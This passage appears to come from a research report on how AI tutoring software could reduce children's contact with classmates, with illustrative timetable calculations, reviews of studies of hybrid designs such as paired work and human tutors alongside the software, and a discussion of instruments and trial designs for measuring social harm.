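The quality of contact ranges from 0, when a child might as well be alone, to 1, when children cooperate or play closely. Restored minutes count only if the child would not have had them anyway. For example, if a girl already belongs to a football team when her lessons move to software, her existing time with the team does not count.

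The following example describes a ten-year-old in an ordinary class with a six-hour school day. All its numbers are illustrative, chosen to roughly match the American observations.

| Part of the day | Minutes | Assumed quality | Weighted minutes of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening or working alone | 240 | 0.1 | 24 |
| Group work | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Lunch, breaks and moving around | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
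| Whole day | 360 | | 94 |

The 260 minutes of lessons include 44 weighted minutes of contact, less than lunch and breaks provide. We assume that children have no contact while using the software, because they wear headphones.

A *weekly supplement* that replaces one hour of average lessons removes about 10 weighted minutes of contact a week (60 × 44 ÷ 260), or 2 a day. Shorter breaks can remove more. Between 1995 and 2017, weekly break time for English children aged 7 to 11 fell by 40 minutes, or 20 weighted minutes at a quality of 0.5.

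A *two-hour block with group afternoons* replaces all the lessons and removes all 44 minutes of contact, but it frees 140 minutes for workshops. If the children cooperate for half of that time and mostly listen or work alone for the rest, the workshops provide 77 minutes of contact (70 × 1 + 70 × 0.1), which is 33 more than the lessons did.

If the software fills all 260 minutes of lessons, with lunch and breaks unchanged, the child loses the same 44 minutes of contact and regains none of it.

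With *all lessons at home*, the child loses the full 94 minutes a day unless the family arranges other contact. Two new two-hour club meetings a week, about as sociable as a school break, would restore 24 minutes a day. Replacing the whole loss would take nearly 16 hours of such meetings a week, or about 8 hours of close cooperation.

The next table adds a second child, whose class does 80 minutes of group work a day instead of 20.

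| Timetable | Contact left each day, ordinary class (94 before) | Contact left each day, class with much group work (148 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | 92 (down 2%) | 143 (down 3%) |
| Two-hour block with group afternoons | 127 (up 35%) | 127 (down 14%) |
| All lessons on software, shared breaks | 50 (down 47%) | 50 (down 66%) |
| All lessons at home, nothing arranged | 0 (down 100%) | 0 (down 100%) |
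| All lessons at home, two new club meetings a week | 24 (down 74%) | 24 (down 84%) |

The same two-hour timetable gives one child more contact and another less. A school cannot tell whether its own students would gain or lose contact without observing their current lessons.

The gain in the ordinary class could also easily disappear. If the software takes three hours instead of two, only 80 minutes remain for workshops, which restore exactly the 44 minutes that the child lost. This is realistic, because Alpha's block usually takes up most of the morning. Afternoons in which an adult talks and children listen would restore much less.

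The assumed quality of ordinary lessons matters as much. Badge data from Lyon suggest that children have a lot of contact while the teacher is teaching. If listening and working alone had a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the lessons would contain 92 weighted minutes and the workshops would restore 91, so the two-hour timetable would make almost no difference. But some of the replaced time may already be solitary. *Logged In, Tuned Out* (Coffey, 2026) reports that American students spend an average of 98 minutes a day on screens at school. An AI tutor that only replaced older software would remove little conversation.

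The right weights depend on the outcome. Children choose their company at break, which helps friendships but often keeps children from different backgrounds apart. For example, lunch and breaks might have a quality weight of 1 for friendship but only 0.1 for mixing with children from other backgrounds. Moving all lessons to software while keeping shared breaks would then remove 31% of the contact that matters for friendship and 81% of the contact that matters for mixing.

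### Which effects are at risk

The next table combines these timetables with the evidence from earlier sections. Its last column rates the evidence that classmates have each effect at all. Nobody has tested most of these effects by comparing children with classmates to children without them.

| Effect of classmates | Timetables that would reduce it most | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to cooperate | All lessons on software; all lessons at home. Group afternoons could increase it | Moderate: several randomized trials, but mostly students' own reports |
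| Picking up habits, good or bad | All lessons at home; to a lesser extent, all lessons on software | Moderate for university students, weak for children |
| Mixing across backgrounds | All lessons on software, even with shared breaks; all lessons at home, unless clubs are mixed | Fairly strong: the Delhi study and many randomized studies of contact |
| Making and keeping friends | All lessons at home with little arranged contact | Weak to moderate: theory and school closures point to a loss, but most home-educated adults report no isolation |
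| Losing learning time to disruption | Any timetable with long solitary blocks | Strong that disruptive classmates do harm, weak that headphones prevent it |
| Being bullied | All lessons at home. Other timetables keep the breaks, when much bullying happens | Moderate: bullying searches fell during closures, though surveys disagree about online bullying |
| Comparing one's rank with others' | Any timetable in which children cannot see one another's progress | Fairly strong that rank matters, none on children without a rank |

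The last three rows include benefits as well as losses. A weekly supplement is too small to change much in any row, unless it replaces the only hour when the class works in groups.

A school could also try to prevent bullying by cutting breaks. Baines describes an English secondary school that opened in 2007 with no playground and no morning break. Its project manager said they had removed "an uncontrollable space to prevent bullying and truancy". If pupils also spent the full day working on software, a timetable like that would remove most of the contact that shared breaks are supposed to protect.

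### What happened in earlier self-paced schools

Schools tried letting children work at their own pace on computers well before conversational AI tutors existed. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, studied schools that had adopted *personalized learning*, which fits lessons to each student's needs, interests and pace. In *Informing Progress*, Pane, Steiner and colleagues (2017) estimated that students gained about 3 percentile points in mathematics relative to similar students elsewhere. The gain in reading could have been due to chance.

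Pane and colleagues found that none of the schools looked as radically different from traditional ones as theory might predict. Teachers and students reported more one-on-one support than a national sample did, and teachers used recent progress data to group students as well as to tailor lessons. According to The Hechinger Report, some schools relied heavily on technology, while others used it sparingly to leave more room for human interaction. RAND's results therefore come mostly from schools that kept lessons but changed them, and they cover teaching and test scores rather than friendships.

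Several teachers at these schools told the researchers that many students worked too slowly when left to set their own pace, EdSurge (2017) reports. If students on the two-hour timetable worked that slowly, they would lose time from their group afternoons.

Summit Learning, a free web platform backed by Mark Zuckerberg, spread much further. By 2019 about 380 schools and 74,000 students used it, according to the National Education Policy Center. Its supporters said that students gained control over their pace and that teachers had more time to talk to students because they no longer had to give and grade tests. Nonprofit Quarterly contrasts these claims with a *New York Times* report from Kansas, where students did most of their work by themselves and one wanted to wear her father's hunting earmuffs to shut out the others.

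Many families disliked the Summit program. In McPherson, Kansas, 77% of the middle-school parents who answered a district survey preferred to keep their child out of a Summit classroom, according to Slashdot's *Kansas Towns 'Rebel' Against Zuckerberg-Funded School Programs*. A survey in Indiana, Pennsylvania, found that 70% of students wanted the program dropped or made optional, and the school board ended it. High school students in Brooklyn walked out in protest.

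These protests are poor evidence of social harm, because they come from places where opposition was strong enough to make the news, and because families also complained of headaches, hand cramps and anxiety. The same platform took up less of the day at a junior high school in Mesa, Arizona, where students spent only a portion of it on laptops, according to The Hechinger Report. One eighth grader there still said he would rather have a teacher guiding him. The time students spend alone evidently depends on more than which software their school chooses.

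McPherson Middle School later asked its 480 students to give up their laptops. According to Fortune, administrators had found students using them for YouTube and games instead of learning. In a self-paced school, students distracted in this way also take longer to finish their work, and in the illustration above, one extra hour at the screen cancelled the whole gain from group afternoons.

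## Designs that combine AI tutoring with classmates

A *hybrid design* is a timetable or tool that combines AI tutoring with planned contact among students or with adults. Schools with AI tutors can use one so that students don't interact only during breaks and afternoon workshops. Researchers have tried five main kinds: alternating between working alone and working together, having two students share one AI, having older students help younger ones, adding adult tutors, and using AI to support a group's discussion.

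Studies of these designs may measure learning, contact or social skills, which are easy to confuse. Two boys who spend ten minutes at a shared screen arguing about last night's match have plenty of contact but probably learn nothing about fractions. If they solve the problems almost in silence, they may learn a lot with little contact. Neither session shows whether their social skills have improved, because a researcher would have to see how they treat someone else on another day.

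### When classmates are on different topics

Self-paced software makes shared work harder to arrange. Suppose 24 children start the year together and by December are spread evenly over eight mathematics topics. Each child then has only two classmates on the same topic. A child has nobody to work with if one of them is ill and she quarrelled with the other yesterday. The jigsaw lesson on drinking water would be impossible with self-pacing, because the whole class has to start that topic on the same day.

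A school can keep the class on one topic and let children differ only in how many problems they finish. A quick child then has to wait for new material, and a slow one may have to move on too early, both of which self-pacing was meant to prevent.

Another solution is to pair a child who has mastered a topic with one who is stuck on it. This works even when children learn at different paces, but one child is teaching the other, so they get less of the negotiation between equals that Piaget thought important.

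A school can also choose group work unrelated to the tutoring software, as Alpha does in its workshops. Children can then work together even if they have reached different points in mathematics, but they still don't discuss mathematics with each other.

### Switching between solitary and shared work

In *It is not either or*, Olsen, Rummel and Aleven (2019) randomly assigned 18 classes of fourth and fifth graders to use fractions software individually, in pairs, or in a mixture of the two. The students used the software for three days and took a test before and after.

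In the mixed classes, children spent the first half of each lesson in pairs, sitting side by side at their own computers. They looked for a mistake in an invented student's work, corrected it, and wrote the student some advice. The whole class then switched to practising alone.

The software gave partners reasons to talk. On some steps, each child answered separately and then saw the other's answer. The two had to agree on one answer before the software marked it. In the classes that always worked in pairs, some practice problems let one child move only the numerators and the other only the denominators, so neither could make a fraction alone.

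| How children worked | Fourth graders' average score, before and after | Fifth graders' average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 31%, then 69% | 53%, then 68% |
| Always alone | 28%, then 49% | 55%, then 74% |
| Always in pairs | 22%, then 46% | 36%, then 66% |

The mixture clearly did best in fourth grade but not in fifth, where children had already studied these topics. A partner may be most useful when the material is new.

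The fourth-grade result is uncertain because only seven classes took part. Each arrangement had two or three classes, so one excellent teacher could have produced much of the gap. The analysis adjusted for differences between school districts but not between classes. Olsen and colleagues also found that children who worked with a partner at least part of the time were more interested in the task than those who always worked alone. The study did not measure whether the children got on better with their classmates.

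Pair-Up, a tool for teachers, lets students switch between working alone and working with a partner at different times. Yang, Echeverria and colleagues (2023, *Pair-Up*) tried it for two lessons each in 11 middle-school classes, with five teachers and 199 students. Everyone began alone on algebra software. The teacher's screen had a card for each student, showing whether they were idle, making many errors or doing well. The tool suggested who might help whom, and the teacher could accept a suggestion or choose a different pair. One partner then solved three equations while the other marked each step and gave hints, with advice from the software on both the algebra and the tutoring. Both then went back to working alone.

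Students spent an average of 12 minutes in pairs over the two lessons, about a quarter of their working time. Much of this contact was shallow. Partners often sat apart, saw only each other's aliases, and communicated by typing. About 43% of what they wrote was greetings, questions about who the other person was, and similar small talk. Another 44% moved the work along without explaining it, and only 13% contained an explanation or a request for one. One student tutor gave a partner an equation to type in and added, "thats what i was told to tell you".

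Pair-Up's trial shows that teachers can manage a class in which students switch between working alone and working together at different times. The trial had no comparison classes, so it cannot show whether students learned more this way, and it did not measure social skills. Just over half of the students thought the mix helped them learn mathematics, and on average they enjoyed working alone slightly more than working together.

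### Two students and one AI

In *triadic programming*, two people and an AI write a computer program together. Daryanto, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) with 20 computing students, each paired with someone they already knew. Partners joined a video call from different places. One typed the code while the other checked it and made suggestions, and they could swap roles at any time. The AI gave hints on request. It also offered a hint unasked when nobody had spoken or typed for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds.

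Each student tried three arrangements for 17 minutes each: with a partner and a shared AI, with a partner but separate AIs, and alone with an AI.

| | Partner and shared AI | Partner and separate AIs | AI with no partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for learning together | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Rating for social presence, the sense of being with someone | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Average number of remarks | 144 | 134 | 36 |
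| Share of the code written by AI | 1.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| Average number of subtasks completed, out of three | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Unsurprisingly, students talked more and felt less alone when they had a partner. They also felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them when they shared an AI, rating this responsibility 6.05 out of 7 on average, compared with less than 3 in both other arrangements. Several explained that they did not want a partner to see them copying.

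This did not work for everyone. One pair took 56% of its code from the AI and barely talked. One of them said this was because they were "so habituated to use AI rather than talking to a human". The classmates Hou and colleagues interviewed had gradually formed a similar habit.

The differences in subtasks completed could easily be due to chance, and Daryanto and colleagues did not test what students had learned. They compared students using an AI alone with students using one alongside a partner, but had no pairs working without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether adding an AI helps a pair.

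A larger experiment did include groups without AI. *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, by Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya, describes an economics course with 140 undergraduates in four sections. After the first exam, the researchers randomly assigned each section a different way to study: alone, in groups, alone with an AI tutor, or in groups with an AI tutor. The tutor asked questions instead of giving answers. On the third exam, the section that studied in groups with the tutor had the highest average score, while the section that studied in groups without it improved less. But only one section tried each arrangement, so livelier students or a better time of day could explain the result.

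Both experiments studied adults. Two nine-year-olds sharing a tutor might talk just as much, or one might take over the keyboard while the other stopped paying attention.

### Older students helping younger ones

A school can also assign someone to keep younger children working on the software. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of this idea. This is the same Stanford research in which children used an AI reading tutor for only a few minutes a week. Only one district used older students; the other used adult staff at an after-school program.

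The helpers met with two to five children at a time but did not teach reading. They spent about ten minutes asking how everyone was doing, kept the children working on the software for 15 minutes, and ended with a few minutes of reflection. Children without helpers could use the software for the full 30 minutes.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Grades 1 to 5, after school | Grades 1 to 3, during school |
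| Helpers | Adult staff | Middle-school students |
| Children with a helper | 84 | 36 |
| Children without a helper | 90 | 145 |
| Weekly use without a helper | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a helper | 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Stories read a week without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Effect on reading scores | None detected | None detected |

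Children with helpers used the software more, even though they had half as much time set aside for it. The gain was still tiny, at about 98 minutes over the whole trial in District B and about 22 in District A. In *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Robinson told Chalkbeat that children in the trials used the AI tutor too little to find out whether it worked.

The increase was larger with middle-school helpers than with adults. However, the districts also differed in the children's ages, the time of day and how much children used the software without help, so the larger increase does not mean that middle-school students are better helpers.

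If the two weekly sessions ran as planned, each child spent 24 to 30 minutes a week talking with a helper and a few other children, far longer than the average child spent on the software. This contact was therefore probably the biggest change, but Robinson and colleagues did not measure friendships, belonging or social skills in the children or their helpers.

A 12-year-old in charge of three seven-year-olds is not their equal and so cannot replace classmates of their own age. But the seven-year-olds also have each other, and the older student may benefit from being needed. There is some evidence that tutoring can change the tutor, though it comes from a program without AI.

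### Adults beside the software

*Apart but Connected* (Carlana and La Ferrara, 2025) reports two randomized trials of an Italian program in which people tutored middle-school students online. Three hours of individual tutoring a week raised mathematics scores by 0.22 SD in 2020, when schools were closed, and by 0.20 SD in 2022, when they were open. Group tutoring had smaller effects. The tutors also became more empathetic.

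The tutoring also improved students' social and emotional skills, aspirations and well-being, but only while schools were closed. In Carlana and La Ferrara's first results from the closures, immigrant children gained most in well-being. One explanation is that a friendly adult helps most when a child sees few other people. If so, a regular human tutor might help a child who learns at home from software more than one who has classmates all day. But the pandemic changed much besides contact at school, so comparing the two years cannot show whether this explanation is right.

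Programs that add adults to AI tutoring usually provide far less adult time. In *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes*, Gurung, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied seventh graders who used mathematics software every Monday while university students tutored them by video. Each tutor had about four students and spent five to eight minutes with each. The researchers compared 356 of these students with 317 similar students who had used the software without tutors at the same school a year earlier.

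By the end of the year, the students with tutors were working on lessons 0.36 grade levels further ahead, but they did no better overall on the state test. At first they spent more time on the software, about 1.7 hours a month compared with 1.4, but the difference shrank over the year. The comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because teachers and other conditions may have changed between the two years.

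In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to use tutors' time better with 635 students in grades 5 to 8. Tutors regularly checked on students in the lower half of each grade, while students in the upper half had to ask for help. After the tutors arrived in spring, students near the middle of their grade spent 25% more time on the software than in autumn, and their growth on the MAP test was 61% higher. All the students had access to tutors in spring, so something else about that term could have contributed.

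Both programs had a serious drawback for contact between classmates, because they put each student alone in a separate video room. Students gained a few minutes with an adult but may have had less chance to talk to the person at the next desk. A school could call such a program "human-AI tutoring" even if its students talked to one another less than before.

In-person tutoring can avoid this. The same 2026 paper describes a year-long randomized trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which each tutor had four students. Two worked with the tutor while the other two used software, and the next day they swapped. Scores on state tests rose by 0.23 SD compared with ordinary schooling, close to the 0.26 SD that an earlier trial found with continuous human tutoring. Students shared the tutor with one other student, but test scores don't measure whether the two became friends.

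AI can also help the adult instead of teaching the child. SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, a program that suggests replies for human tutors to use in text chats. Among 1,000 primary-school students, those whose tutors had the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. These tutors also more often asked students to explain their thinking. Like the LearnLM trial, this one took place in private chats, so it involved no contact with classmates.

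### AI that joins or watches a group

A teacher with seven groups cannot sit with all of them at once. An AI could notice that a group has stalled and either prompt a quiet member or alert the teacher.

In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked students what an AI teammate should do. At a five-day summer camp, 24 children solved mathematics problems in groups, with and without an AI teammate, and then designed their own. They wanted the AI to know mathematics well but defer to the group, and to offer hints and check their work before giving answers. They also wanted to control when it spoke and how much it said. They preferred a friendly expert to an exaggerated character.

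These preferences could help designers, but the camp did not test effects on learning or social skills. Lyu and colleagues also describe PeerGPT, an earlier system that took part in children's group activities or moderated them. Its developers found it workable but had trouble with its timing and with deciding how much authority to give it.

The programmers in Daryanto's study rated the AI's interruptions as much less disruptive when both partners received them together (2.7) than when each partner had a separate AI (6.2). An AI that privately gives each child in a group different advice may make it harder for the children to work together.

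An AI that joins a group as a teammate could also take a child's place. In *Exploring AI Peer in Collaborative Mathematics Learning* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers pretended to be students and solved equations with an AI peer. Some felt less embarrassed about making mistakes than they would have with a classmate. That might encourage a frightened child to try, but a child who always chose the AI would never learn that most classmates soon forget a wrong answer.

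The better evidence comes from software that organizes a group without joining it, such as PeerLearning.net. Trials of that software found social benefits, but they do not show that an AI that can follow and interrupt the group's conversation would do as well.

### What each design costs, and whom it may leave out

Adults are the most expensive addition. According to Gurung and colleagues' 2025 paper, one popular program costs about $30 per student per subject each year (about $12,000 for a school of 400), software with some human tutoring costs $397 to $700 per student (about $159,000 to $280,000), and intensive human tutoring costs $3,500 to $4,300 per student (about $1.4 million to $1.7 million). The alternating arrangement in Bhatt's trial reduced the cost of intensive tutoring by 30%.

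Working with classmates costs nothing extra, but someone has to organize it. The two Pair-Up teachers who carried tablets found their lessons at least as easy to manage as usual, but a special-education teacher working at a desktop computer found hers harder. Teachers accepted the tool's suggestions for 48% of the pairs they formed. They could overrule it when they had information it lacked, such as that two students disliked each other. Older helpers need training and a free period at the right time, and District B had enough of them for only 36 of its 181 children.

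The special-education teacher worried that switching frequently between working alone and in pairs would be too much for some of her students, so she paired and separated everyone at the same time. This lost the benefit of self-pacing, but she had to give instructions only once. She still thought the advantages outweighed the disadvantages.

The teachers using Pair-Up also left about 20 students on their own throughout. These students made mistakes on 23% of steps when working alone, compared with 15% for the other students. Some may have preferred solitude or already had help from the teacher, while others had trouble working with classmates. A tool for pairing students could therefore miss those who most need help with both mathematics and working with others. A teacher could try a short task with one patient partner before expecting such a child to join a group of four.

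Three of the five teachers preferred students not to know who their partners were, partly to prevent teasing and shouting across the room. This may protect a vulnerable child, but two students who never learn each other's names are unlikely to become friends. Among the students, 59% would have liked to choose their partners. If they always chose, they might stick to friends like themselves and lose the mixing that Rao found valuable in Delhi.

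In *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 teachers and 13 students to explore a compromise between teacher and student control. They recommend that teachers give clear guidance at the start and give students more control as the activity goes on. Nobody has yet tested whether this produces better partnerships.

### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they do some good, with the best-supported first.

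| Design | Learning | Contact between students | Social skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult tutors beside the software | Improved in a year-long randomized trial in person; mixed results online | Not measured; separate video rooms may reduce it | Improved by human tutoring without AI, but only during school closures |
| Switching between solitary and shared work | Improved in fourth grade but not fifth | Built into the lesson, but often shallow in Pair-Up | Not measured |
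| Older students helping younger ones | No gain in reading, despite slightly more use of the software | Built into the sessions but not measured | Not measured |
| Two students sharing one AI | Unclear: no gain in tasks completed, and higher exam scores in one section of a course | Much more talk than with AI alone | Not measured |
| AI that joins or watches a group | Not measured at the summer camp | Not measured | Not measured, though simpler software that organizes groups has support |

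Adult tutors rank first mainly because of their effect on learning. The SCALE Initiative similarly finds the best evidence for live teaching by people, and less evidence as people become less directly involved. But an adult tutor is a poor substitute for classmates, especially if each child meets the tutor alone.

A school that wants children to learn from software and still work with one another has more reason to try alternating solitary and shared work. It could copy the fractions lessons, in which partners sat side by side and the whole class worked on one topic, and let children practice at their own pace. Instruction would be less individualized, and a child who was three topics ahead would sometimes have to return to fractions and explain them to a classmate.

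## How to measure the social harm

Trials of AI tutors, including those of most of the hybrid designs above, have rarely measured how children get on with one another. Researchers have instruments for this, many of them inexpensive and long established. But each can produce wrong results, and some are most likely to do so when a school takes classmates away.

### What each instrument asks

| Instrument | Sample item or task | What it can detect |
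|---|---|---|
| Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ) | A parent or teacher marks "Rather solitary, tends to play alone" as not true, somewhat true or certainly true | Trouble with other children, and helpfulness |
| Belonging scale | "I feel like I belong at school" | Whether a student feels accepted |
| Loneliness scale | "How often do you feel left out?" | Unhappiness that adults may not notice |
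| Friendship nominations | Each child ticks the names of friends on a class list | Mutual friendships, children nobody names, and splits between groups |
| Observed group task | Two strangers build a bridge from one sheet of cardboard | How children handle a disagreement |
| Sharing game | A child divides ten tokens with an unknown child | Generosity when it costs something |
| Time diary | For each half-hour of yesterday, the child notes what they did and with whom | Minutes spent with other children |
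| School records | Absences, fights and suspensions | Serious trouble, and avoidance of school |

The SDQ is one of the most widely used questionnaires on children's behaviour. According to SDQinfo's *What is the SDQ?*, it measures 25 traits in five groups of five, including peer problems and prosocial behaviour. Parents and teachers can complete it for children aged 4 to 17, and children can complete it themselves from about 11. A follow-up version covers the last month instead of the last six, so recent changes are more likely to show up in a trial.

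The peer-problems scale of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ) has only five questions, which is not many for something as complicated as getting on with other children. *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales* (Keller, Langmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 5,224 German adolescents with those of their parents. The scale's reliability, meaning how well its items agree with one another, was 0.58 for the adolescents and 0.65 for the parents. A perfect score would be 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. *The validity, reliability and normative scores* reports a reliability of only 0.30 for both adolescents and parents in a Chinese sample. The German adolescents also reported more peer problems than their parents did, averaging 1.98 out of 10 against 1.36, so a trial that asked only parents could miss some of the harm.

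Two of the five peer items are hard to interpret in a study of AI tutoring: whether the child is solitary, and whether the child gets on better with adults than with other children. A girl who spends every morning with software and a friendly guide might score worse on both because of her timetable, even if she makes friends easily. Researchers should therefore report the items separately as well as the total. SDQinfo suggests merging the peer and emotional scales in samples where few children have serious problems, but here a merged score would not show whether a child was losing friends or having stomach-aches.

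Teachers seem to be the best informants in ordinary schools. Feng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the reliability and predictive power of child, teacher, and guardian reports*, studied primary school children in Mianzhu, China. Ratings of the same child by the child, a teacher and a guardian barely agreed, with average correlations of 0.15 to 0.18. The teachers' ratings were the most consistent and the best at predicting test scores and behaviour a year later. Teachers may not have this advantage where software does the teaching, because a guide who mostly sees children in headphones has fewer chances than a classroom teacher to watch how they treat each other.

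Belonging scales have a different weakness, as similar questions can produce different results. PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, asks students whether they feel they belong at school and includes items such as "I feel awkward and out of place in my school" (quoted in Tes). A broader index adds whether students make friends easily and whether others seem to like them, according to Schools Week. FE News' *Four in ten Pupils don't feel like they Belong at School* describes an analysis of 4,763 English pupils. Those who strongly disagreed that they belonged scored almost a full grade lower per subject in exams than those who strongly agreed, even after adjusting for earlier results and bullying. With the broader six-item index, the link disappeared. The report attributes this to the index mixing belonging with related things, including bullying.

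A student can also feel they belong at school because they like an adult there, so neither version separates the influence of classmates from that of adults. The phrase "at school" may not mean anything to a child taught at home.

*Recommended measures for adults and children*, guidance from Britain's Office for National Statistics, has four loneliness questions for ages 10 to 15. One is a direct question about how often the child feels lonely. The other three are indirect, such as "How often do you feel you have no one to talk to?" The Campaign to End Loneliness explains that people may hide their loneliness when asked directly because of the stigma. Chatbots make answers to the indirect questions harder to interpret, because a boy who chats with one every evening could truthfully say that he hardly ever lacks someone to talk to.

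In friendship nominations, every child in a class names their friends. If two children name each other, the friendship is probably real, and a child whom nobody names may need help whatever their questionnaire results. But the method needs nearly everyone to take part. If a fifth of a class does not answer, only about 64% of mutual friendships can be detected, because both children must answer (0.8 × 0.8). A school with more absent children will therefore appear to have fewer friendships than it does. A class list also leaves out friends from outside the class, such as football teammates, who may be making up for lost contact at school.

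Researchers can extend these maps to include AI. *Heterogeneous Interaction Network Analysis (HINA)* (Feng, Gasevic and colleagues, 2026) links each student to combinations of an action and a partner, so that "seeking help from a peer" and "seeking help from an AI" are separate points on the map. In a classroom with AI tutors, such a map could show requests for help moving from classmates to software even if the number of requests stayed the same. Making one would require records of conversations between children, which are much harder to collect than chat logs.

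Watching children work together avoids relying on anyone's account of their behaviour. But a few minutes with one partner is a small sample, and a tired or bossy partner can change the result, so each child needs several partners. The people scoring the videos should not know which kind of school each child attends. The task should also be new to all the children. If one group of schools has spent the year building things from cardboard, a test that involves building a cardboard bridge will partly measure that practice.

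Sharing games, such as the ones Rao used in Delhi, are quicker and easier to score. But a child who gives away half her tokens may still be bad at taking turns. The Montreal training had no measurable effect on altruism, although it seems to have improved the boys' schooling and work as adults. Researchers who relied on a sharing game alone would probably have concluded that the program failed.

Time diaries are the most direct measure of how much time with other people tutoring displaces, but children forget and guess, and a diary cannot show whether an hour together was friendly. School records cost almost nothing to collect, and behaviour in ninth grade predicts graduation better than test scores do. But records depend partly on the school's rules. *Promise and Paradox* (West, Kraft and colleagues, 2016) found that eighth graders at popular charter schools in Boston were absent two-thirds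 as often as those at district schools but spent nearly twice as long suspended, probably because the charter schools punished more readily.

Interpreting records of fights also requires a measure of how much contact students have with each other. Suppose a school moves its lessons to software, contact between students falls by half, and fights fall by 40%. The school is safer, but fights per hour of contact have risen by 20% (0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2), which could mean that the students have become worse at getting along.

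### When the yardstick changes

A girl who is asked whether she is good at taking turns has to compare herself with somebody, usually the children around her. If they are unusually patient, she may rate herself low no matter how patient she is. This is *reference bias*, an error that arises when people answer the same question by different standards, even if they all answer honestly.

West and colleagues found an example in the same Boston schools. The popular charters admitted students by lottery, so the researchers could compare applicants who were offered places with those who were not. Each year at a charter lowered students' ratings of their own self-control by 0.21 standard deviations, but their absences fell by about 1.4 days and their math scores seemed to rise. Charter students also described their schools as stricter and more demanding. They had probably started judging themselves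 by a higher standard rather than lost self-control, though the comparison included only 200 students.

*Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on nearly 230,000 adolescents. In Mexico, the researchers compared two year groups at each of 562 high schools. Students in the year group with better grades rated themselves as less persevering than equally successful students in the other year group. In an American district, students' self-ratings were affected only by the grades of schoolmates who shared a lesson with them. Students with high-achieving classmates also thought "a lot of homework" meant more hours than other students did.

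The third study included a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Students at 15 charter schools had nine minutes to do easy subtraction or switch to games and videos. Within each school, students who did more subtraction were more likely to finish college within six years, as were those who rated their own self-control higher. When schools were compared with each other, those whose students did more subtraction had higher college graduation rates, but those whose students rated themselves higher had lower rates.

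Lira and colleagues estimate that having peers one SD higher in achievement lowers a student's self-rating by 0.1 to 0.2 SD. A trial of AI tutoring might be designed to detect a loss of 0.1 SD, so this bias in self-ratings could be as large as the effect.

None of these studies removed classmates completely, and nobody knows which way the ratings would move if they did. Suppose working alone makes a boy 0.10 SD less cooperative but, without a very helpful classmate to compare himself with, he rates himself 0.15 SD too generously. The questionnaire will show a gain of 0.05 SD. He might instead compare himself with a tutor that never loses patience, and rate himself too harshly. Loneliness questions have a similar problem, since a child may not feel left out at a school where everyone works alone.

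Elder and Zhou (2021), in *The Black-White Gap in Noncognitive Skills among Elementary School Children*, found that American teachers appear to rate children relative to others in the same school. Correcting for this nearly doubled the estimated gap between Black and white children. If every child at a school became a little worse at sharing, teachers' ratings might therefore show no change.

One remedy is an *anchoring vignette*, a short description that every child rates before rating themselves. For example, children might read, "Sam lets other children choose the game about half the time. How good is Sam at sharing?" A child who is hard on Sam is probably hard on herself, so researchers adjust her score upward. Lira and colleagues warn that vignettes do not always work, and that they take time and require reading ability, which is a serious drawback with eight-year-olds. Questions about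 specific events, such as how many times the child worked with a classmate this week, help somewhat. Lira and colleagues prefer to combine several methods, including ratings from trained observers, who have seen many children and so can compare each child with many others.

The way a survey is given can also change students' answers. *Sensitivity of Self-reported Noncognitive Skills to Survey Administration Conditions* describes two experiments in which this happened. In one, researchers told students why noncognitive skills are important. A guide who introduces the survey with a speech about teamwork could accidentally influence answers in the same way, so every school in a trial should use the same script.

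### A trial that assigns whole schools

The best trial would assign schools, rather than children, to tutoring software by lottery. Suppose half of a class of 24 moves to the software. Each remaining child then has 11 possible partners instead of 23. If working alone lowers social skills by 0.20 SD, and having fewer partners lowers the other children's by 0.08 SD, a comparison within the class shows a loss of only 0.12 SD. Such effects on untreated children are called *spillovers*. Assigning whole grades would be better than assigning individual children, but children in different grades still meet at lunch, on the bus and in clubs.

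A trial can also measure the spillover. In some extra schools, a lottery would give the software to half of the children, and researchers would compare the half without it with children at schools that have no AI tutor.

The main trial needs three groups of schools. The first teaches its core subjects with AI alone, the second uses the same software but spends part of the time on structured group work, and the third keeps ordinary lessons. All three should have school days of the same length.

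| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| AI alone and ordinary lessons | The total effect of replacing shared lessons |
| AI with group work and AI alone | How much group work adds when children use the same software |
| AI with group work and ordinary lessons | Whether the combination is as good as what it replaces |

Children may not follow the assigned timetable. In Tennessee, students barely used their AI tutor, and many of the comparison students also practised on software. Researchers should measure time on the software from its logs, and estimate time with classmates from diaries, badges or observers on randomly chosen days. If children in the AI-only schools chat across the table all morning, a finding of no harm is weak evidence that silent work is harmless.

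The main analysis should keep every child in the group the lottery assigned them to, even if the family quits the software. This means finding and testing children who have moved away, which is expensive.

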